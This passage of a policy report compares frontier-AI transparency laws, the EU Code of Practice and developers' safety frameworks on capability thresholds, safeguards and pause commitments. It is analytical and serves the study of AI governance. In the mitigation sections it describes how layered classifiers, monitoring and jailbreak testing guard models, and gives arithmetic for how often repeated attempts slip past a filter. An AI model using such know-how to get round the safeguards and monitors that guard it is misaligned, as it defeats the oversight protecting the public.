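| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; weight security; conditions for halting development; full elicitation |
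| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; full elicitation; timing of evaluations |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; both halting conditions; full elicitation; timing of evaluations |

The comparison somewhat favors the developers that wrote frameworks first, because METR examined the versions in force in December 2025, and those developers had already revised theirs by then. Still, three newcomers wrote complete frameworks at their first attempt or soon after, so inexperience alone does not explain the gaps.

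A legal mandate would fill some of these gaps. If the state laws covered them, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA would have to describe how they set capability thresholds, and Naver would also have to describe how it secures its model weights. The gaps on elicitation, timing and halting would remain because they are not among the ten topics.

A framework can also address a required topic without covering it adequately. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI's framework a D because it had no procedure for how crossing a threshold would affect a release decision. Its reviewers found more to praise in Meta's framework, which had added detail on how the company identifies risks and how those risks could lead to harm. Both companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the mandates have so far done more to expand existing frameworks than to create new ones.

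All of this evidence is about what companies wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks were recent and no standard external audit existed.

### Small companies and cheaper training

California's legislature deliberately exempted smaller companies. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but lawmakers raised it to $500 million in September 2025 to address objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic supported the law partly because it spares smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens".

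The case for the exemption is that a framework costs a small company relatively more. The company needs people who can test for biological, cyber and other dangers, and lawyers to make sure it keeps every promise it publishes. If its model is well behind the leaders', those tests may add nothing to what larger developers have already reported. Heavy requirements could also leave the market to a few very large companies. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited reach.

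This argument supports the computing threshold better than the revenue threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A start-up that can pay for that can probably afford to write a framework, and having few customers does not make its model safer.

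The Reason Foundation warns that a fixed computing threshold will miss models that are just as powerful but took less computing to train. It says training methods usually double in efficiency every 16 months. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take half as many by May 2027 and a tenth as many by the middle of 2030. If the first model to pass the hospital test needed 10^26 operations, a company could build an equally capable model a few years later without state law requiring even a transparency report.

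One answer is that society would have had those years to prepare. Larger developers would have reported the danger first, and hospitals could have used the earlier models to find and fix their own security weaknesses. This answer works better for hacking than for biological weapons, because defenses such as vaccines take longer to build. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed".

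Without a change to the law, falling prices could also make it too broad, so that it eventually applies to ordinary models far behind the most advanced ones. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that more models will cross the law's threshold as computing improves and investment continues, and gives this as the reason for the yearly review by California's Department of Technology.

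The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider whether:

- a company can tell before training whether the law will cover it;
- the test is simple to apply;
- outsiders can verify the result;
- the definition matches federal law and international standards.

These criteria favor a count of operations over a test of what a model can do, since nobody knows a model's abilities before training it. But outsiders struggle to verify the count while companies keep it secret. The department could address that by recommending that developers disclose it.

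The review may not help with dangerous models below the threshold. SB 53 requires the department to keep the definitions focused on models "at the frontier" and on "well-resourced" large developers. As leading developers train with more computing power, those instructions favor raising the threshold, even as models below it become more capable. The department also cannot change the definitions itself. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. If California's legislature changed the threshold, New York and Illinois would keep the old one until they acted too. Singer and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's system for years.

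The EU can get around this problem because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations, provided its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. A dangerous model trained with less compute could therefore come under the AI Act without an amendment, once officials had noticed it.

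## Who decides which capabilities count as dangerous?

The state laws use a count of computing operations to determine which developers they cover, but they let those developers decide which of their models are dangerous.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a company to describe how it defines the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them. The thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a developer can set just one. New York and Illinois give developers the same freedom.

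A company probably needs at least one threshold, but it can set that threshold wherever it likes. The argument that a company with no thresholds has nothing to describe is weak, because the next topic on the list is how the company applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments" under the threshold clause. Without a threshold, there would be no such results.

### Why 50 casualties is not a threshold

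The definition of catastrophic risk specifies an amount of harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company has to make several estimates to get from that amount to a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do in a test, before any disaster happens.

If a model breaks into the test hospital in six attempts out of ten, whether more than 50 real patients would be seriously injured still depends on how many hospitals run similar software, whether criminals could get the model to help them, and how well nurses and doctors cope when the network fails. An attack using the same model, with the same test score, might seriously harm 60 patients if a large hospital loses its systems for a day, but five if the hospital restores them within an hour.

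The company also has to decide how likely the disaster must be for the risk to count. The statutes require the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but set no minimum probability. One company might treat a 1 percent chance per year as material, while another might ignore anything below 10 percent.

OpenAI's two frameworks show that capability thresholds can stay almost the same even when the definition of severe harm changes. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's voluntary policy, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework OpenAI wrote for the law uses the much lower figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Yet the legal framework's second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the voluntary "High" and "Critical" thresholds almost word for word. When it published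 the legal framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said it had applied relevant parts of its voluntary approach. OpenAI evidently did not derive the thresholds from the figures in the statute, though keeping them may be reasonable, because someone who can make a known pathogen might kill 60 people or 6,000.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Suppose a company's entire entry on thresholds reads: "We consider a model dangerous when our experts judge that it gives attackers meaningful help."

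In California, the company could argue that it has described an approach, which is to rely on expert judgment. In New York, the attorney general could ask which experts decide, what tests they look at, what counts as "meaningful" and what happens when they disagree. A single sentence doesn't cover any of this, and failing to publish a "compliant document" can bring a penalty.

The difference could well matter in court. New York's legislature copied most of California's list and changed these words, and courts usually assume that a legislature makes such a change for a reason. "Handles" also suggests what a company does, whereas "approaches" could cover its general outlook.

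New York's wording is still limited, because "in detail" applies to the description, not the threshold. The company could describe at length how it chooses its experts and how often they meet without committing to a level of ability. An attorney general could demand a fuller account of the process, but would struggle to demand a numerical threshold. The new state office might use its rulemaking power to narrow the gap, for instance by listing what a detailed description must contain.

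No court has interpreted either phrase. If companies publish one framework for every state, as seems likely, the New York wording will determine how much detail Californians get too.

### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat a model's ability to help with biological weapons as a danger, but they differ on how much help counts as dangerous. The table takes its definitions from OpenAI's legal framework, Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework and Anthropic's voluntary policy of July 2026. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, so its legal thresholds may differ from those in the table.

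| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| What the help leads to | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in the company's reference scenarios |
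| Compared with | No date given | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Second threshold | Higher: the model replaces scarce, world-leading specialists in making a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Higher: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a pathogen by itself | Lower: a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" |

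Anthropic and OpenAI define the attackers in the first row by their training, while Google DeepMind defines them by their resources. A wealthy group with no scientists would fit Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions more easily than Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI mostly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, because it believes nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

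### One test result, three answers

Suppose a company tests a new model with 40 biology graduates who have never worked with dangerous pathogens. All of them have a search engine and textbooks, and half also use the model. Each writes a plan for making a harmless stand-in for a known biological agent.

Experts judge nine of the 20 plans written with the model to be workable, but only two of the 20 written without it. They also estimate that a small group with little money could use the real agent to kill about 200 people.

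| Framework | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model reaches the second of three tiers | Novices got meaningful help in making a known threat, and the tier sets no minimum number of deaths |
| Anthropic | The model probably stays below both thresholds | The policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as a fundamental destabilization of global systems |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches the lower threshold, or the main one | The answer depends on whether 200 deaths count as "significant" or "severe" |

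An attack that killed 200 people would far exceed the state laws' figure of 50. Yet all three companies could apply their thresholds honestly and still reach different conclusions about the same model. The frameworks also differ on what each company would then have to do.

The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose a third group of 20 graduates had used an AI model from 2024 and written eight workable plans. The new model would then add a great deal compared with a search engine but almost nothing compared with older AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to use the search engine comparison, because their thresholds exclude recent AI from the baseline. Anthropic's main threshold has no such rule, although its higher threshold suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023.

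The state laws favor comparing a model with what people could find without AI. They exclude risks from information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss a biological risk just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

None of the three frameworks sets a pass mark for an experiment like this one. OpenAI fixes performance levels in advance for its preliminary tests, then makes "a holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model becomes dangerous, and concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the April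 version of the framework an improvement but still too dependent on the company's internal judgment.

### How fast is too fast?

The companies use more numbers in their thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Suppose a model triples the pace of AI progress for six months.

A model that tripled the pace of AI progress would cross Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of the pace with automation as a plausible cause. Tripling the pace would not be enough to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which requires progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months, or an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. Google DeepMind's staff would have to judge whether the model had made progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates.

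Even a numerical threshold needs careful wording. Readers could take the February 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, to mean either twice as much progress or twice as much output per researcher. The two can differ widely, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the rate at which models improve. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress.

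The company also has to measure the pace and decide how much of any increase is due to AI. Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI put the fivefold speed-up in its voluntary framework but not in the loss-of-control tiers of its legal framework, so the law's adherence duty probably doesn't apply to that figure.

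### Risk tiers in the EU Code

The EU Code requires companies to be more specific. Under Commitment 4, a signatory must set out in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The tiers may also take account of the model's tendencies or estimates of risk.

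The signatory must then explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works. These rules are its acceptance criteria. When it applies them, it must leave a safety margin for weak tests, unreliable mitigations and later improvements to the model. It then considers the result when deciding whether to proceed.

The hospital-test company might write these tiers:

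| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks in only when a human guides each step |
| 2 | Breaks in alone at least once in ten attempts |
| 3 | Breaks in alone at least five times in ten, on a network with all current security updates |

Suppose a company's best model is at tier 2 and has not yet reached tier 3. As a safety margin, the company decides to treat three successes in ten as if they were five. If its next model succeeds four times, the company has to treat it as a tier 3 model. It cannot simply claim that the threshold was always seven. It may revise its framework, but it has to give the AI Office the new version with an explanation.

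The company still chose every number in the table. It could have set tier 3 at nine successes in ten, and the Code contains no official figure to compare that with. But the AI Office can challenge the company's justification, and the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever tiers the company chose. No state official has a comparable power over thresholds.

METR (2025) built a template mainly from the Code, with sections on accepting risk and on "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". The template supplies headings and some sample language, but companies have to fill in the placeholders.

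The requirement that tiers be "measurable" may also prove weak. OpenAI describes its cyberattack tiers as "measurable thresholds", but a model reaches the second one by giving small organizations "substantial capability uplift", and two testers could easily disagree on what is substantial. OpenAI's public summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of four risks for which the Code always requires them. OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

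### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how much companies commit to when they write their own rules. They scored the same twelve frameworks that METR had compared, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company received between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

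Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best framework on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |
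| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The top scores are lower in the area that includes thresholds than in any other, so a company could improve less there by copying its rivals than it could in governance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest on thresholds described in words, with 50 percent each. On numerical thresholds, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. Many companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

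Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none stated this as a combination of severity and probability. xAI came closer than most by naming a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. Like the figures in the state laws, this describes an amount of harm rather than a level of capability. The companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk, and their plans for preventing loss of control were weak.

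These scores warrant some caution. The researchers chose a demanding standard, and a young industry was bound to fall short of practices that aviation developed over decades. They also scored what companies had written without judging whether it was sensible, so a company could get a high mark for a precise threshold that it had set far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

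In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute also found that even the leading companies' updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It advised Anthropic to replace thresholds described in words with numerical ones tied to risk, and urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

### Should developers set their own thresholds?

The main argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that nobody yet knows how to set them well. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed one. For example, its 2023 policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Within about a year, Anthropic switched to a test it considered stronger, and it acknowledged that one reading of its policy would have required it to amend the text as well. If a legislature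 had written the old tasks into a statute, every developer might have had to keep using them until lawmakers amended the law.

Thresholds also change quickly. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and revised the one for new biological weapons in May.

Critics can reply that a law could set the level of danger and let an agency update the tests. For example, it might define a dangerous model as one that enables a novice to make a known pathogen. Critics can also argue that a company should take precautions early if it can't measure an ability precisely, but the state laws allow it to wait. Defenders could answer that a level set too early might be badly wrong, and that an agency would need specialists the states mostly lack.

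The most obvious objection to the present arrangement is that a company has a financial interest in the model it is judging to be dangerous or safe. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of those results, but no rule required it to keep them.

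Companies sometimes reach conclusions about their own models that go against their interest in a quick release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra was the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which calls for stronger safeguards. But two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains this threshold. A company can thus judge a model against a threshold that it is free to change.

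Developer-set thresholds also make companies hard to compare. The New York State Senate's text, like California's findings, calls for "standardized, and objective disclosures", yet the threshold clause lets each company set its own thresholds. If two companies both report that a model is below their threshold for biological weapons, a reader can't tell which model is safer. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is. It thinks third parties should eventually decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

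Variety could be useful while the right threshold is unknown, because companies can learn from one another. OpenAI says it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and on Anthropic's policy for some of its internal reports. But more than three years after Anthropic published the first policy, the leading companies still disagree about which attackers to consider, how much harm to require and what baseline to compare against.

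Lawmakers could make it easier to compare developers' models, without choosing a threshold themselves, by requiring every large developer to run the same few tests and publish the raw results. Anyone could then apply OpenAI's threshold to Anthropic's model, or vice versa. SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessments each company chose to make under its own framework.

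## Do the laws require any particular safeguard?

The state laws require a company to describe how it applies mitigations to a dangerous model, but they do not specify which ones to use or how much risk may remain afterward. The EU Code also leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, but requires them to be strong enough to make the risk acceptable.

### The mitigation clauses

Two of the ten required topics deal with safeguards against misuse and loss of control. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the first is how a company approaches "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", based on its tests for dangerous capabilities. The second is how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The Illinois General Assembly copied both clauses. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education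 (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same two topics.

"Adequacy" is the closest the state laws come to a standard, but they do not define it or specify what a company must do if it finds its safeguards inadequate. Suppose the company with the hospital test adds a filter that blocks requests for hacking help. Its review board finds that the filter stops only half of the test attacks and calls it inadequate, but the chief executive releases the model anyway. If the company's framework makes the board's opinion advisory, the release complies with the framework. The original RAISE Act and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have limited risky releases.

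An attorney general could argue that the definition of a frontier AI framework sets a minimum requirement, because a framework has to contain protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A document with no way to mitigate anything arguably isn't a framework. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. A court that accepted this argument might require a company to include some safeguard, but the argument would not help the court decide how strong that safeguard had to be.

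### "Due care"

The California and New York legislatures both wrote that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks.

This language appears in a statement of legislative intent. It describes what safety depends on but doesn't order developers to do anything, so it creates no duty to be careful. The requirements are in later clauses, which use the word "shall." The penalties cover specific failures, such as breaking a framework, and carelessness is not among them.

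A court could still use the statement to interpret an unclear provision, for example when deciding whether a one-line entry on mitigations is enough. In California, the company would have a good argument that legislators required transparency and only hoped for due care, because the statement declares an intent to create more transparency, "but" then adds that safety will depend partly on due care. New York replaced "but" with "and", which weakens this argument slightly. The Illinois Act has no such statement.

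### What companies promise voluntarily

Voluntary frameworks say more about what a company will do after a model crosses a threshold. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve several protections for models that reach its main threshold for chemical and biological weapons, including:

- classifiers, which are AI models that detect and block dangerous requests or answers;
- access controls, so that only trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers;
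- continual testing for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

A plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 and described as non-binding explains how such layers work together. One set of classifiers checks each request, and the answer as the model writes it. Another set examines the conversation more slowly. A model that uses little compute scans the conversation first and sends anything suspicious to a more capable model. When the company discovers a new jailbreak, it updates its defenses.

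The layers matter because attackers can keep trying. Suppose a filter misses 2 percent of hacking requests, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 50 differently worded requests has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). If a monitoring system closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 6 percent (1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 0.06) until the attacker opens another account.

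Anthropic also recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model. This standard covers the risk that remains after safeguards, and the state laws have no equivalent. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but does not guarantee that it always will, because attackers adapt.

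Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's earlier policies set the mitigations required at each level of capability. Under the May 2025 version, the company also had to confirm that a model did not need stronger mitigations.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release its most dangerous models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI announced stronger requirements for meeting that standard in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, approved of the general approach to misuse but called the standard "super vague", because it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. The criticism is fair, but even a vague promise to reduce risk before release commits OpenAI to more than the state laws do. By September 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so this promise may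 change.

### Commitment 5 of the EU Code

Commitment 5 of the EU Code requires signatories to apply "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout a model's life so that its systemic risks are acceptable. Appropriate mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model. Signatories must also take into account how they release the model.

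How a company releases a model can change which safeguards work, because the company can filter requests only on its own servers. If the hospital-test company plans to publish its model's weights, it might need to remove dangerous material from the training data or delay publication.

The Code lists these and other measures as examples:

- filtering the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model;
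- training the model to refuse certain requests;
- limiting access to vetted users at first, then expanding it gradually;
- giving other organizations tools to reduce the risk;
- using techniques that provide strong quantitative guarantees about the model's behavior;
- identifying AI agents and monitoring incidents that involve them.

A signatory can choose a different safeguard, but not simply the cheapest one. Under the Code's introductory principles, appropriate measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. If a much better filter than its own is available, a company may need to adopt it or achieve similar protection another way. Methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently also count as advancing the state of the art.

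The signatory's report to the AI Office must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. This lets officials see how heavily the signatory relies on its safeguards. If a new jailbreak makes those safeguards materially less effective, the signatory may have to reassess its framework before the yearly review.

The word "acceptable" is the weak point because each signatory writes its own criteria for it. A company with lenient criteria could decide that it needs few safeguards, but following the Code is not conclusive proof that the company has complied with the AI Act.

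### A promise to "consider" safeguards

Suppose the hospital-test company's entire entry on mitigations reads: "If a model breaks into our test hospital, we will consider appropriate safeguards before release."

| Mandate | Is the sentence enough? | What must the company do if a model breaks in? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Uncertain | Consider safeguards |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, because it lacks detail | Consider safeguards, using the process it should have described |
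| Illinois Act | Uncertain | Consider safeguards, and expect an auditor to look for evidence that it did |
| EU Code | No | Make the risk acceptable before proceeding |
| EU AI Act, for a company that has not signed the Code | The Act does not require a framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risk |

California's attorney general could object that the law requires the company to describe how it applies mitigations, while this sentence covers only whether it will apply any. The company could answer that its approach is to consider them. It could strengthen its position by adding, "If our safety team decides that safeguards are necessary, it will select and install them." The longer version describes a way to mitigate risk but still does not require the company to use it.

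In New York, as with thresholds, the company could describe its process at length and keep the right to do nothing.

Suppose a model breaks in. Three executives discuss safeguards for 20 minutes, decide that adding them would delay the release, and approve the model without any. The company has kept its promise, and in Illinois an auditor could examine the minutes of the meeting and find that it complied.

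In its transparency report, the company still has to summarize the steps it took under its framework. If it writes "we addressed hacking risk in line with our framework", it could mislead readers into thinking it had installed safeguards. An accurate report would say that the company considered safeguards and adopted none. Customers could then avoid the model, and legislators could respond.

SB 53 gives no state official the power to order a company to install a filter, even in an emergency. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that disclosure and verification may be too slow to protect the public from unexpected dangers. It recommends that any federal law give government experts the authority to plan for and respond to a catastrophic risk. For now, California's attorney general can seek a court order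 only under older laws, as in his suit against OpenAI.

### Does the best-practice clause require safeguards?

The state laws do not require particular safeguards, but three features of the legal system put pressure on companies to adopt some. One is that a company must describe, under the first of the ten topics, how it incorporates national standards, international standards, and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework.

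This pressure is weak. A company could write that it reviews common practices every year and adopts those that suit its models. An attorney general who wanted more would first have to prove that a consensus existed. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 described measures against misuse. This suggests agreement that a developer should have some safeguards, but it does not show agreement on which ones or how well they should work.

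"Consensus" also sets a lower standard than the Code's "state of the art". If nine developers use a simple filter and a tenth adds effective monitoring, the consensus practice is the filter, while the state of the art probably includes the monitoring. If most developers weakened their safeguards, the consensus would weaken too.

### Could a victim cite a rival's framework?

Someone injured in an attack can still sue the developer for negligence. They generally have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

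A victim suing one developer could cite a rival's framework as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If Anthropic publicly promises classifiers and monitoring for dangerous models, a competitor will find it hard to claim that nobody knew about such measures or that they were impractical. The victim would not have to show that every developer used them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. The court ruled that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

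In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the same court later compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose better monitoring would cost the hospital-test company $5 million a year and lower the annual chance of an attack causing $2 billion in harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. The monitoring would prevent an expected $20 million in harm each year, four times its cost, so leaving it out would look unreasonable. Courts rarely have such clear numbers in real cases.

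In its defense, the company could argue that its rival's promises were unusually cautious, that the attacker's crime was the real cause of the injury, or that the attacker would have succeeded with another model. The two causation arguments may be the hardest to overcome, especially if similar models were freely available.

Negligence law could put much more pressure on companies than the state penalties, because damages for a mass-casualty attack could far exceed $1 million. But a victim can usually recover damages only after someone has been hurt, and no court is known to have found a developer negligent for lacking safeguards described in a rival's framework. California's suit against OpenAI relies on other legal grounds. Congress could also restrict negligence claims in a future AI law, although Anthropic has proposed that federal legislation generally preserve them.

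### Writing a safeguard down

A company's duty to adhere to its legal framework creates the most direct pressure to use a safeguard, but only after the company has promised that safeguard in the framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the clause on outside assessors in the California and New York laws as "a self-described policy commitment". The mitigation clauses work the same way.

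Suppose the company promises in its framework to filter every customer request to any model that has broken into its test hospital. If engineers switch off the filter for a weekend to save money, the company has violated SB 53, even if nobody misuses the model. If someone does misuse it and people are hurt, the violation might also help the victims prove negligence. California law presumes negligence when a company's violation of a statute causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to the people it was meant to protect. The company could reply that SB 53 was meant to inform the public, and the sentence about transparency in the legislature's findings would support that argument.

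As with a promised test, the company can avoid this pressure by using vaguer wording, amending the framework in time or putting the commitment in a separate document. Anthropic's legal framework covers its "approach to mitigations", while OpenAI says its voluntary framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The adherence duty probably does not cover those extra practices.

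The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is the main public test of this pressure so far. No action on it has been announced, so companies cannot yet tell how strictly California will enforce a written promise of safeguards.

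## Why do the state laws contain no duty to pause?

The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024, and Governor Hochul signed New York's in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Under the resulting state laws, a company decides for itself whether to release a model, unless its own framework limits that choice.

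AI developers had been promising to pause since 2023. Some of their promises went further than either bill, because they covered training as well as release. Developers have since weakened those promises, and their reasons help show what a legal duty could and could not achieve.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic made the first pause commitment in its September 2023 policy, which sorted models into safety levels and set precautions for each. If a model was about to reach a level whose precautions were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were.

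Such a pause works only if it starts before the dangerous ability appears. Anthropic therefore wanted its tests to give early warning, with a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If it expected a dangerous ability at 6 × 10^26 operations, its tests should have shown warning signs at about 10^26. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed buffer with more general requirements, explaining that the science of testing was not "mature enough" for it to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Anthropic still promised to pause, but outsiders could no longer tell as easily when a pause should have begun.

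The Seoul commitments of May 2024 spread the idea to most of the industry. Signatories pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They described this as a step for extreme cases. Each company was to set its own thresholds, so the signatories that never published a framework have no point at which they must stop.

Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company would release a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had worked out which safeguards would be adequate. Astra became the first model to reach that level in September 2026, when OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

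Google DeepMind's commitment to pause was looser from the start. Under its May 2024 framework, if a model came close to a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In a later version, it wrote only that its response might include a pause.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that carry on, so the leading companies wrote exceptions into their policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. As Williams and Freund point out, the exception in the October 2024 version was much broader. Anthropic could now lower its precautions if another developer had passed, or was about to pass,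 one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

Google DeepMind added in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

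Suppose the company with the hospital test has paused a model because its filter is not ready, and a rival releases a model that is equally good at hacking but has no filter. Criminals can use the rival's model, so the company's pause now protects hospitals much less. An exception to the pause is reasonable here. The exception is more dangerous when two companies each believe the other is about to release a model without safeguards, because both can then lower their precautions before either has done anything wrong.

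On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment. Its main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do, which was also the reason for its weaker promises on weight security. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

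A second reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring a very costly pause. A strict promise could therefore make the company's public account of its models less accurate.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first, described earlier, is when it has a clear lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay its own highly capable models until its protections were at least as good. The second promise does not apply if even one of those competitors is careless or secretive.

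### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

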